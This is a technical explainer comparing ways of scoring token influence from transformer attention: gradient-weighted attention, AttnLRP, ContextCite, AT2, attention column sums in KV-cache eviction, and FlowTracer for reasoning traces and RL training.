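Rollout, flow and RIFT start by averaging the heads of each layer, so a head that strongly affects the output counts no more than one that barely affects it. Other methods weight the heads unequally. Some multiply each attention weight by a gradient, which measures how strongly the output would respond to a change in that weight. AT2 (Attribution with Attention) instead uses ablations to learn how much each head should count.

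### What an average assumes

A layer's attention output is a sum in which each head multiplies its own weights by its own projected value vectors. Replacing every head's weight with the mean weight ā leaves the sum unchanged if source j has the same projected vector in all H heads:

Σₕ aₕ(i,j) ṽ(j) = H · ā(i,j) ṽ(j)

Averaging over heads assumes that a given weight means the same in every head, which isn't true in practice because heads have different matrices. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) found that a few specialised heads in translation models contribute most to translation and that many of the others can be removed. Averaging over layers also assumes that a weight of 0.3 means the same in layer 2 as in layer 30, where the source's vector may contain information from many other tokens.

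Suppose a model reads "Anna lives in Paris. Ben lives in Rome. Anna lives in" and has to produce the next word. At the last position, one head retrieves the answer and another mostly reads the first token, which is an attention sink. Ignoring the other tokens, their weights might be:

| Score | First token | "Paris" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval head | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Sink head | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
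| Mean of both | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Maximum of both | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The mean ranks the first token highest. The maximum ranks "Paris" highest, with the first token close behind. Using only the retrieval head also ranks "Paris" highest but puts the first token last.

Taking the maximum across heads keeps a strong signal from a single head, even when that signal is irrelevant. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so a token gets a high maximum if just one of 1,024 heads attends to it heavily. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) selects information by taking maxima and lists this as a limitation, along with the method's reliance on the quality of the model's attention.

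Choosing a subset of heads works well in this example only because we already know which head retrieves the answer. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (2024) first identifies important heads in every layer and then traces the output back through only those heads, so its scores depend on a separate method for judging which heads are important.

Like rollout scores, these are the same for every candidate word, because the model computes the attention weights at the last position before it scores any candidates. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that a model choosing between "cat" and "dog" would probably attend to tokens relevant to both, whichever word it produced.

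### Multiplying weights by gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, use gradients to decide how much each head counts. They choose an output y, such as the score of one class, and compute how fast it would change with each attention weight. They multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, and average over the heads:

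Ā(i,j) = (1/H) Σₕ max(0, aₕ(i,j) · ∂y/∂aₕ(i,j))

In the example, suppose that each unit of the retrieval head's attention to the token "Paris" adds 4 to the score of the candidate "Paris" and subtracts 1 from the score of "Rome". Each unit of its attention to the token "Rome" adds 4 to the score of "Rome" and subtracts 1 from the score of "Paris". The sink head's attention affects neither score. For the candidate "Paris", the retrieval head's products are 0, 2.8 and −0.2. Clipping negative products to zero and averaging over the two heads gives 0, 1.4 and 0. For the candidate "Rome", the result is 0, 0 and 0.4. The sink no longer appears in either candidate's map, and the two maps differ.

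As in ALTI, clipping removes evidence against the output. The token "Rome" lowers the score of "Paris" by 0.2 but gets a score of zero, like the first token. Because clipping comes before averaging, a source that adds 2 through one head and subtracts 2 through another gets a score of 1, although its total contribution is zero.

To combine the layers, Chefer and colleagues start with the identity matrix and update it once per layer, from the input upwards:

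R ← R + ĀR

After two layers, R = I + Ā₁ + Ā₂ + Ā₂Ā₁. This is rollout's matrix product without the rescaling that makes each row sum to one. For a classifier, the scores are the row of R for the classification token. In models that combine text and images, some attention layers let tokens of one type attend to tokens of the other. For these layers, Chefer and colleagues do rescale part of R, so that a token's own information and the information it took from other tokens count equally.

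The product Ā₂Ā₁ is hard to interpret because the gradient for a first-layer weight already includes the later layers' effects, so multiplying by Ā₂ counts those layers twice. The scores also depend on the scale of y. Suppose one token gets 0.3 from the single-layer terms, and another gets 0.2 from those terms and 0.05 from the product. The first token leads by 0.30 to 0.25. Tripling y triples the single-layer terms but multiplies the product by nine, so the second token then leads by 1.05 to 0.90.

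Another weakness of gradients is that they treat each attention weight as if it could change alone, although the softmax makes a head's weights sum to one. If all sources have the same value vector in some head, moving attention between them does not change the head's output. Yet every weight in that head may have a gradient of 5, and the products of weight and gradient are then the attention weights multiplied by five.

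Chefer and colleagues tested the method on ViT-Base, an image classifier, by removing image patches in order of their scores and measuring the area under the resulting performance curve:

| Order of removal | Raw attention | Rollout | Weights × gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores first (higher is better) | 45.55 | 53.10 | 54.61 |
| Highest scores first (lower is better) | 23.99 | 20.05 | 17.32 |

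The improvement over rollout is modest. When they computed gradients for the correct class instead of the predicted one, the results improved slightly, to 55.67 and 16.72. They take this as evidence that the maps are specific to a class. Rollout can't improve this way because it produces only one map per image.

The advantage was much larger for DETR, an object detector whose decoder reads from an encoder. Chefer and colleagues turned each method's scores into outlines of the detected objects and compared them with outlines drawn by people. The average precision was 13.1 for their method, 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. This test excluded small objects and counted loose matches as correct. It also measures whether the scores cover the object, although a detector could rely on the background.

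In a model that answers questions about images, they removed image regions, starting with the lowest-scoring, and found that accuracy held up well even after more than 80% were gone. This is better evidence because it measures the effect on the model's answers.

### Gradients as capacities

Attention flow can use the same edge weights. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht tried three kinds of capacity in their joint version of flow: the average attention weight, the average positive part of the gradient, and the average positive part of weight times gradient. The last is Chefer and colleagues' Ā. Their test masks the highest-scoring tokens, and higher results are better:

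| Capacities | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Gradients | 0.412 | 0.491 | 0.396 | 0.421 | 0.366 |
| Weights × gradients | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| Integrated gradients (no flow) | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |

Multiplying by gradients improved flow on all five datasets. The combined version also beat integrated gradients on all five, though by only 0.005 on Amazon and AG News. Two other methods did better on Yelp. The better of the two scored 0.443 using only the last layer's attention, with each head weighted by its relevance to the output. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht suggest that slang and typing errors in Yelp reviews caused this result, but they didn't test this.

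They also masked the lowest-scoring tokens, which should barely change the prediction. The combined version did best on every dataset except Yelp. On IMDb, the probability fell by only 0.014, compared with 0.061 for flow with plain attention weights. The plain version's results on Amazon are identical to three decimals in both tests, which is probably a copying error.

The gradients account for much of the improvement. On IMDb, capacities that ignore the attention weights scored 0.491, and including the weights added only 0.007. On the other datasets, including them added between 0.015 and 0.033.

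The input tokens' scores add up to the total flow, not to the model's output. With gradients in the capacities, this total depends on the chosen output but does not equal it. In the example, the total flow is 1.4 for "Paris" and 0.4 for "Rome", while the two input tokens' actual contributions add up to 2.6 and 0.1, respectively.

### Passing the output backwards with AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does try to conserve the output. It starts with the score of the chosen output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. The amounts, called relevances, should have the same total in every layer. For a neuron with output zⱼ and inputs xᵢ weighted by wⱼᵢ, the basic rule is

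Rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ xᵢ Rⱼ / zⱼ

For example, suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −1 to a neuron, so its output is 5. If the neuron's relevance is 10, the inputs get relevances of 12 and −2. Unlike Chefer and colleagues' scores, relevances can be negative.

The standard rule doesn't suit attention, which contains a softmax and multiplies computed quantities together. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived new rules for these steps. When a head multiplies an attention weight by a value, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. The half that goes to the weight then passes back through the softmax to the attention scores and on to the queries and keys. If attention score xᵢ produces weight sᵢ, and the weights have relevances Rⱼ, the score gets

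xᵢ (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ)

In the first section's example, scores of 0, 1.95 and 0.69 gave weights of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. If the second weight has a relevance of 1 and the others have none, the scores receive relevances of 0, 0.585 and −0.138, which add up to about 0.45. Achtibat and colleagues assign the other 0.55 to a bias term, because a softmax returns positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. They regard this relevance as preserved, but it never reaches a token, so the tokens' relevances needn't add up to the output. Earlier versions of LRP enforced strict conservation at this step, which Achtibat and colleagues say can make the results numerically unstable.

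AttnLRP also passes relevance through the feed-forward blocks. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions of LRP for transformers left these blocks out. Achtibat and colleagues used the relevances of individual neurons, which an attention map does not show, to find one involved in completing "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". They changed the answer to "Desert" by switching that neuron off and activating another.

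The AttnLRP paper reports that its method is more faithful than competing methods on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and takes about as much computation as one backward pass. It also criticises an earlier method by Chefer and colleagues, which multiplied gradients by relevances instead of by attention weights, because the result approximates an average of squared relevances, which no longer adds up to the output.

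*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) later questioned the rule that splits relevance in half, proving that AttnLRP can give different scores to two models that compute the same function. In linear attention, which has no softmax, the output is a product of query, key and value, q·k·v, and a program can compute either q·k or k·v first. If it starts with q·k, the value gets half of the relevance, and the query and key get a quarter each. If it starts with k·v, the query gets half, and the key and value get a quarter each. The source token supplies the key and the value, so it gets three quarters of the relevance in the first case and half in the second.

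The same paper found that passing relevance back only through the values, and not through the softmax, brought the scores closer to the effects of removing tokens. This is surprising, because removing a token also changes the attention weights. A rule that covers more of the computation can therefore predict influence less accurately if it handles part of that computation badly.

Conservation alone also isn't evidence of faithfulness, because a method that assigned the whole output to the first token of every prompt would conserve it. Sarpong and Commey add that most attribution scores, including all gradient-based ones, describe causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

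### Where a score stops measuring attention

A sum of attention weights with fixed coefficients still measures attention, since a token can score high only if some head attends to it. Multiplying the weights by gradients computed for each prompt removes this requirement. A weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 300 gives 3, while a weight of 0.9 with a gradient of 3 gives 2.7, so the first token ranks higher although the head barely attends to it. This ranking may well be correct as an estimate of influence, but the scores no longer show where the model attended.

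Flow with gradient capacities goes further by leaving out the attention weights. AttnLRP is in effect also a gradient method. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies it to forecasting models and expresses it as the input multiplied by a gradient, with modified rules for attention, normalisation and other nonlinear steps. This calculation uses the attention weights along with the rest of the model.

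*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* also uses the Hessian, which measures how the gradient changes. It combines this with a gate on which tokens can receive credit and a measure of how the predicted distribution shifts. The Hessian helps where the gradient is misleading over larger changes, but it wouldn't help with the capped film classifier from the first section, where both are zero. HETA needs more time and memory than simpler methods and becomes less efficient on long texts.

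### Average attention in ContextCite

The simplest way to use all the heads is to average them. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) tested this in *ContextCite* on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. The models answered questions about Wikipedia articles, answered questions that required several documents, and summarised news. The researchers used up to 1,000 examples per dataset. For each sentence of a response, they gave every source sentence an attention score, which was the sum of its tokens' weights, averaged over all heads in all layers.

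ContextCite scores sentences without using attention. It deletes random sets of sentences, measures the probability of the original response each time, and fits a linear model that predicts this probability (on a logit scale) from the sentences that remain. Each sentence's coefficient is its score. The fitting procedure favours solutions in which most coefficients are zero, because usually only a few sentences matter. In one case, 32 rounds of deletion were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

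Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama 3 8B but did quite poorly on Phi-3-mini. Both models answered the same kinds of questions, so the difference must come largely from how each model uses its attention heads. A good result on one model is therefore little reason to trust average attention on another.

### One coefficient per head

AT2, from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, keeps the attention weights but replaces the average with learned coefficients. A source s can be a token, a sentence or a longer passage. For head h in layer l, AT2 adds up the weights that each generated token gives to the tokens of the source, then averages over the generated tokens Y:

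Attnₗₕ(s) = (1/|Y|) Σ_{y∈Y} Σ_{i∈s} aₗₕ(y,i)

Suppose a source has two tokens. If one generated token gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.2, and the next gives them 0.05 each, the sums are 0.3 and 0.1, and the average is 0.2. AT2 then multiplies each head's number by that head's coefficient θ and adds up the results:

score(s) = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ Attnₗₕ(s)

In the example with Paris and Rome, coefficients of 2 for the retrieval head and −0.1 for the sink head would give the first token 0.13, "Paris" 1.40 and "Rome" 0.37. The ranking matches the retrieval head's own ranking. But "Rome" still gets a positive score, even though it counts against the answer "Paris", because each head has a single coefficient, positive or negative, that applies to every token the head attends to.

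Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn the coefficients from 32 ablations of each of 2,000 examples. In every ablation, they hide each source with a probability of one half and measure the probability of the original response on a logit scale. The prediction for that ablation is the sum of the scores of the sources that remain visible. All coefficients start equal, which is the same as average attention, and training adjusts them to raise the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Because correlation doesn't depend on scale, the scores predict the relative but not the absolute sizes of effects.

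The coefficients are fitted once for each model, not for each prompt, so scoring a new response requires no ablations. Fitting them takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes (ordinary runs of the model). A method that needs 32 passes for each response uses more compute overall after about 2,000 responses.

AT2 uses only the attention weights from the generated tokens directly to the source's positions in each layer, without multiplying weights across layers or tracing paths. Ignoring paths may matter less than it seems, since Jin and colleagues' largest-attention-weight score also ignores them and did better than rollout.

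### How well AT2 predicts ablations

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini with four datasets of news summaries and questions about documents. They also tested it on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model that writes intermediate thoughts before it answers. For that model, the task was to find which thoughts, and which parts of any accompanying text, influenced the final answer. They used 400 examples per dataset and measured the top-5 drop and the linear datamodeling score, with both tokens and sentences as sources.

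AT2 did better than average attention and a gradient baseline that adds up the absolute gradients for a source's tokens. It performed about as well as ContextCite, which used a substantial number of ablations for every response, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for sentences.

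Learned coefficients can capture differences between heads, as in one example from Phi-3.5-mini. The model had read a report of an American football game, and the sentence to explain listed one player's field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. Head 4 in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report, while two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words. Average attention gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

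These tests are strong evidence that attention weights contain information about influence that a plain average can lose. AT2 has an advantage over the simpler average-attention and gradient baselines, because only AT2 was trained on an objective that closely resembles the linear datamodeling score. The test examples were new, so AT2 did not simply memorise effects. But its coefficients reflect what happens when sources are hidden, so they might predict the effects of replacing words less well.

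The researchers also used AT2 to select the most important passages for questions from HotpotQA, then had the models answer again using only those passages. On 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than selecting passages by average attention or with 32 ablations per question. However, they had trained this version of AT2 on HotpotQA, and better answers are only indirect evidence of influence, because removing irrelevant passages helps even if the model had mostly ignored them.

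AT2 sums separate scores, so it can't represent redundancy, as when either of two sentences is enough for the answer. Like plain attention, it also can't distinguish between candidates for the first generated word. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect that more accurate scores would need information beyond attention weights, and possibly more computation.

### Why the average works for some models

The ContextCite experiments didn't explain why average attention worked on Llama and failed on Phi, but AT2's coefficients offer a clue. In Phi-3.5-mini, the large coefficients are concentrated in the middle layers. In Llama 3.1 8B and the reasoning model, they are spread more evenly. An average over all layers is therefore closer to the learned weighting in Llama than in Phi. (FlowTracer, a method covered in the next section, also uses middle layers.)

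A simple calculation shows how concentration could cause such a failure. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads. Each useful head gives the relevant sentence 0.4 more attention than a distracting one, and every other head gives the distracting sentence 0.02 more. If 100 heads are useful, the relevant sentence gets 0.022 more attention than the distracting one, averaged over all heads. If only 30 are useful, it gets about 0.007 less, even though those 30 heads still give it much more attention.

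This explanation is plausible but unproven. The coefficients come from slightly newer models than the ones in the ContextCite tests. A large coefficient also doesn't always mean that a head is important, because a head whose weights barely differ between sources needs a large coefficient to affect the ranking. Another possible cause is attention sinks inside the source text, which would raise the average scores of the sentences that contain them. Repeating the ContextCite tests with the average restricted to Phi's middle layers would help to separate these explanations.

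### Recovering weights from fused attention code

AT2 and the gradient-weighted methods, like RIFT, need attention weights that fast implementations such as FlashAttention don't return. These implementations fuse the steps of attention into one operation, compute the weights in small blocks and discard them after use.

AT2 needs only a small part of a model's attention weights. For a sentence of 50 generated tokens after a 10,000-token prompt, it needs about half a billion of Llama 3.1 8B's attention weights, while the prompt alone has about 51 billion. It can recompute the ones it needs from each layer's input vectors, which the model can save as it runs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that, even with this recomputation, AT2 on Llama 3.1 8B took less than half the time of one forward pass and about an eighth of the time of one backward pass.

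Methods that multiply attention weights by gradients can't save as much, because combining the layers requires the weights for every attending token in every layer and a gradient for each weight. Fused attention code returns neither the weights nor their gradients. Chefer and colleagues' method needs only small additions to ordinary attention code, whereas LRP requires new backward rules throughout the network. Plain input gradients work with fused code, but they still need a backward pass, and they predicted the effects of ablation less well than AT2 did.

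## Normalising edge weights between generated tokens

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, and each token becomes input for the tokens after it. To trace influence from the question to the answer, researchers often use a simpler graph than the one in attention rollout, with one node per token instead of one per token and layer. An edge runs from each token to each later token. Its weight is the attention from the later token to the earlier one, averaged over a chosen set of heads and layers.

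Merging the layers loses their order. Suppose token 2 attends to token 1 only in layer 20, and token 3 attends to token 2 only in layer 10. Attention can't carry information from token 1 through token 2 to token 3, but the merged graph contains that path. In generated text, such a path may still reflect real influence, because what one position attends to affects which token the model generates next.

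### Reader totals and source totals

The softmax makes each reader's weights sum to one, but it does not fix the total that a source receives from its readers. In the last layer of the three-token example, the rows are (1, 0, 0), (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). The column sums, which are the totals for each source, are 1.5, 1.3 and 0.2. Token 1 ranks first mainly because it has three readers, including itself, while token 2 has two and token 3 has one. Dividing each total by the source's number of readers gives 0.5, 0.65 and 0.2, which puts token 2 first.

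Column means reduce the advantage of early tokens but don't remove it. A reader near the start of a text has few sources to choose from, so each gets a large weight. If every reader in a 1,000-token text spread its attention evenly, the scores would be:

| Score | Token 1 | Token 100 | Token 500 | Token 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column sum | 7.49 | 2.31 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Column mean | 0.0075 | 0.0026 | 0.0014 | 0.0011 |
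| Sum over the last 100 readers | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

Only the last row treats the four tokens equally, because it counts the same readers for each of them.

### Column sums in cache eviction

The bias matters in practice because some systems use column sums to choose which tokens to drop from a model's cache. During text generation, this cache stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. *H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the cache takes up 180 GB for a model with 30 billion parameters and 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each. The paper's method keeps the cache at a fixed size by evicting the token that has received the least total attention so far. It also keeps the most recent tokens, which would otherwise be evicted first because few tokens have attended to them yet.

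Zhang and colleagues found that a small set of tokens collects most of the accumulated attention. When they masked these tokens, accuracy dropped drastically. OPT-30B largely kept its performance with a cache a fifth of the normal size when the cache held these tokens and the recent ones. High column sums therefore identify tokens that the model needs. But these tokens probably include attention sinks, and removing sinks is known to damage a model whatever they contain. This makes the result weaker evidence about tokens with ordinary content.

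Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AhaKV*, proved that the column sum falls with position. They assume that the entries of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so that all the weights in a row have the same expected value. Tokens j and j + 1 then expect equal attention from every reader they share. Token j has one more reader, namely itself, so

E[S(j+1)] − E[S(j)] = −E[a(j,j)] < 0

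where S is the column sum. Under this assumption the expected drop is exactly 1/j. Real queries and keys aren't independent, but the bias appears in real models too. In one Llama 2 head reading 3,600 tokens, H2O mostly evicted tokens after position 1,500.

Gu and colleagues count only the attention from the most recent tokens, as in the last row of the table. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) instead divides each token's total by its time in the cache, which is close to a column mean. *Compactor* (2025) drops the causal mask when it computes the scores, so every token can attend to every other. This removes the dependence on order, but the resulting weights describe attention that never occurs in the model.

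### Value vectors and the effect of eviction

Column sums also leave out the value vectors. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, multiplied each column sum by the length of the token's value vector, measured as the sum of its absolute entries. With half of the cache removed, this method beat H2O on 12 of 16 long-text tasks with each of Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. Most of the gains were small, but on one task Vicuna's score rose from 79.1 to 86.6, about what it reached with a full cache.

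The method needs an exception for sinks, which score low because of their short value vectors. Evicting them would shift their attention to other tokens, so Guo and colleagues always keep the first few tokens.

*CAOTE* (2025) builds this shift of attention into the score. After token j leaves the cache, the softmax divides the remaining weights by 1 − a(j). For a single reader with output o, the output therefore moves by

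a(j) / (1 − a(j)) × ‖o − v(j)‖

In the earlier two-source example, the formula gives 1.86 for the first, sink-like source and 0.47 for the second. Scores based on vector length or direction ranked the second source higher.

The evidence for using value vectors in eviction is mixed. *KVCompose* (2025) reports that their lengths vary by a factor of up to about 100, but found attention alone a reliable criterion for its own method. Eviction benchmarks may also be a poor way to compare scores. In *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (2026), accumulated attention did about as well as a simple rule that keeps recently used tokens and protects certain others. If such a rule is enough, a good benchmark result is weak evidence that a score ranks the remaining tokens correctly.

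### Following attention for several steps

A token's column mean counts only the attention it receives directly. Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, treat an attention matrix as a random walk from each token to the tokens it attends to. Taking one step from a random token gives the column means. Taking many steps gives a score they call TokenRank, in which attention from important tokens counts for more. They also divide each column by its total and run the walk in the other direction, from each token to the tokens that attend to it.

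This method was developed for image models, which have no causal mask. In a decoder, the first walk ends at the first token whatever the text, as in rollout with many layers, and the second likewise ends at the last token, which no other token can attend to.

One remedy is to make the walk restart. Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, use a version of PageRank, the algorithm Google devised to rank web pages:

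r ← α r Q + (1 − α) u

Here Q contains the probabilities of moving between tokens, u is a starting distribution that favours recent tokens, and α is the chance of continuing instead of restarting. The eviction score is the result multiplied by the length of the value vector. In a test on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, PageRank and a direct-attention score used the same starting attention. PageRank was better at identifying which tokens later tokens would attend to, and evicting tokens by its scores changed the model's output less.

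The advantage was less consistent on full tasks. With 90% of the cache removed, the paper's main method averaged 36.9 on long-text tasks for Llama, compared with 35.8 for the best competing method. For Gemma 3 12B, a competing method that uses only direct attention scored 38.4, while the better of the paper's two variants scored 37.6.

### Weighting edges by what reaches the answer

PageRank does not measure a token's influence on a particular output, so a token that many others attend to can score high even if they all belong to a passage that the model later abandons. One could instead score tokens by adding up the attention that the answer tokens give them directly, as *GraphGhost* (2025) does for a baseline. This would miss any premise that the model used early on and never attended to again.

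Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, follow all paths from the question to the answer. Their method, FlowTracer, starts with the merged graph, where W(i,k) is the attention that reader k gives to source i. It then computes how strongly each token is connected to the answer. This reachability score h is 1 for an answer token (in the simplest case of one answer token), and for any earlier token it is

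h(i) = Σₖ W(i,k) h(k), summed over later tokens k

One pass from the end of the text to the start computes all the scores, which equal the sum over all paths to the answer of the products of their weights. FlowTracer then replaces each edge weight with

W′(i,k) = W(i,k) h(k) / h(i)

The new weights leaving a token sum to one, because the numerators add up to h(i) by definition:

Σₖ W′(i,k) = Σₖ W(i,k) h(k) / h(i) = h(i) / h(i) = 1

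Each token therefore passes on exactly what it receives, and an edge to a token with no connection to the answer gets a weight of zero. Finally, FlowTracer divides one unit of flow equally among the question tokens and sends it forward:

f(k) = Σᵢ f(i) W′(i,k)

Although Dong and colleagues call the edge weights capacities, this isn't a maximum flow. The flow simply splits in proportion to the weights.

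Suppose token 1 is the question, token 4 is the answer, and the model wrote tokens 2 and 3 in between. Token 2 can read only token 1, so that edge has a weight of 1. (The example leaves out attention from a token to itself.) Token 3 gives 0.9 to token 1 and 0.1 to token 2. Token 4 gives 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7 to tokens 1, 2 and 3. The reachability scores are:

- Token 4: 1
- Token 3: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7
- Token 2: 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.17
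- Token 1: 1 × 0.17 + 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 1

A simpler way to make the outgoing weights sum to one is to divide them by their total, which is 2.1 for token 1. The two methods give:

| Edge | Attention weight | Divided by outgoing total | Weighted by the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.476 | 0.17 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.9 | 0.429 | 0.63 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.20 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
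| 2 to 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |

Division by totals sends almost half of token 1's flow to token 2, even though token 2 gave all its attention to token 1 only because it had nothing else to attend to. Answer weighting sends token 2 much less because later tokens hardly attend to it. The total flow through token 2 is 0.48 with division by totals and 0.17 with answer weighting. For token 3, the totals are 0.67 and 0.70.

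The difference is larger when there are dead ends, meaning tokens that no later token reads. If we added one that read only token 1, division by totals would send it 1/3.1, or 32%, of token 1's flow, none of which would reach the answer, while answer weighting would send it nothing.

### What the reweighting changes

Multiplying the new weights along a path cancels all the intermediate values of h. With one answer token, the result is the product of the original attention weights divided by h of the first token. In the example, the path through all four tokens has a product of 1 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 before reweighting and 0.17 × 0.41 × 1 = 0.07 after. The reweighting therefore doesn't change the relative weights of two paths from the same question token.

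Dong and colleagues argue that normalising edge weights removes bias caused by path length. Normalisation does keep the total flow from shrinking along the paths, but a path of ten edges, each with weight 0.5, still carries only about 0.2% as much as a single edge of weight 0.5 from the same token.

With one question token, the flow through each token in the example equals its reachability score: 0.17 for token 2 and 0.7 for token 3. Following the original weights backwards from the answer gives the same numbers, since each reader's weights already sum to one. FlowTracer gives different results only when the question has several tokens, because it assigns each of them the same amount of flow, however weakly that token is connected to the answer.

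This can greatly inflate some scores. Suppose the question has two tokens, and the answer gives 0.99 of its attention to the first and 0.01 to an intermediate token that reads only the second. Each question token sends out half the flow, so the intermediate token scores 0.5, whereas tracing back from the answer would give it 0.01. Real questions contain many words that hardly matter, so starting with shares proportional to h might work better.

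### Masking high-flow tokens

Dong and colleagues tested the scores on 500 problems from GSM8K. They had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solve each problem. They then cut its response at a random point, chose 20% of the tokens before the cut, and hid those tokens from all later ones while the model rewrote the rest.

| Hidden tokens | Answer changed | Changed between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
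| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The ranking clearly separates tokens that matter when hidden from tokens that don't. The table has no baseline row for rewriting the text without hiding anything. If the model sampled its new words at random, as it did the first time, some answers would have changed anyway, though the bottom row suggests that chance accounts for at most about 15%.

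The difference between the two columns is surprisingly large. In the top row, 31% of responses changed their answer without switching between right and wrong, so they must have been wrong both times, unless only the notation changed. Much of the effect on answers therefore seems to come from problems the model was already getting wrong, where its answers may be less stable. The right-hand column is better evidence, and it shows a gap of about ten percentage points between high-flow and random tokens.

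The test also doesn't compare FlowTracer with simpler scores such as column means, which might do equally well. In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, an earlier paper from much of the same team, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested a version of column means on 70 mathematics problems. They scored each token by the average attention it received from tokens 10 to 100 positions later, using the heads that attend furthest back. They then replaced single tokens with other likely candidates and let the model continue. The new text shared fewer content words with the original when the replaced token had a high score (an overlap of 0.534) than when it had a low one (0.631). This overlap measures influence on the later text, not on the answer, so the two tests don't show which score is better.

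### Gains in training

Both papers also used their scores to train models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes the tokens of the better solutions more likely and those of the worse ones less likely. The standard method, GRPO, gives every token in a solution the same weight. FlowTracer multiplies the weight by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens with the highest flow. Collecting the attention weights takes one extra pass through the model, which makes each training step 2.1% to 4.5% longer.

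Li and colleagues used the same share of tokens and the same factor for column means. Their best method combined column means with a measure of how far back each token reads. The average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, and on a number puzzle called Countdown, were:

| Tokens with extra weight | Qwen3-4B, short texts | Qwen3-8B, short texts | Qwen3-4B, long texts | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
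| None (GRPO) | 37.1 | 39.4 | 44.8 | 52.6 |
| Column means | 38.2 | 42.1 | 47.1 | 60.4 |
| Column means and reading distance | 39.2 | 43.2 | 47.3 | 63.1 |
| FlowTracer | 39.4 | 43.4 | 48.6 | 63.2 |

FlowTracer did better than column means in every setting, but it clearly beat the combined method only on long texts. The attention baseline in Dong and colleagues' comparison makes FlowTracer's lead look larger. On short mathematics texts, that baseline has the same scores as a weaker variant from the earlier paper, so FlowTracer appears to lead by 0.8 and 2.1 points instead of 0.2.

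The results also depend strongly on the settings. For the 8B model on short texts, raising the weight of the top 40% of tokens gave 43.4, while raising the top 20% or top 60% gave only about 40. Raising the weight of the bottom 40% gave 37.8, worse than GRPO. When Dong and colleagues multiplied each token's weight directly by its flow, the 4B model's average fell to 28.7. The flow scores are therefore useful for ranking tokens, but not for measuring how much credit each token deserves.

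In the 4B model, attention from the middle layers (15 to 25) gave better training results than attention from earlier layers, later layers or an average of all layers. AT2's learned coefficients for Phi-3.5-mini were also largest in the middle layers, which makes it more plausible that a plain average over all layers dilutes useful weights.

However, better training is only indirect evidence of influence. A model could learn more when certain tokens count for more in training, even if those tokens had little effect on the answers they appeared in.

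### Flow through punctuation

Many high-flow tokens are punctuation marks, line breaks, variable names or mathematical operators. Dong and colleagues separated delimiters from content tokens and gave extra weight to the top 40% of each group in turn. On short texts with the 4B model, weighting delimiters raised the average from 37.1 to 38.8 and weighting content tokens raised it to 37.6, while the full method reached 39.4. Delimiters alone gave about three quarters of the full method's gain. The comparison doesn't include randomly chosen delimiters, so it is unclear how much of their effect depends on the flow scores and how much on favouring punctuation in general.

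A full stop could receive a lot of flow for at least two reasons. Its vector may hold a summary of the preceding sentence, which later tokens get by attending to it. *LLM-Microscope* supports this with its good reconstructions of earlier text from punctuation vectors. The full stop may instead be an attention sink. Guo and colleagues found that Llama 2 often has a second sink at the first full stop or line break of a text, with a value vector close to zero in most heads. FlowTracer ignores value vectors, so it can give the same score to a full stop that passes on the content of a whole sentence and one that passes on almost nothing.

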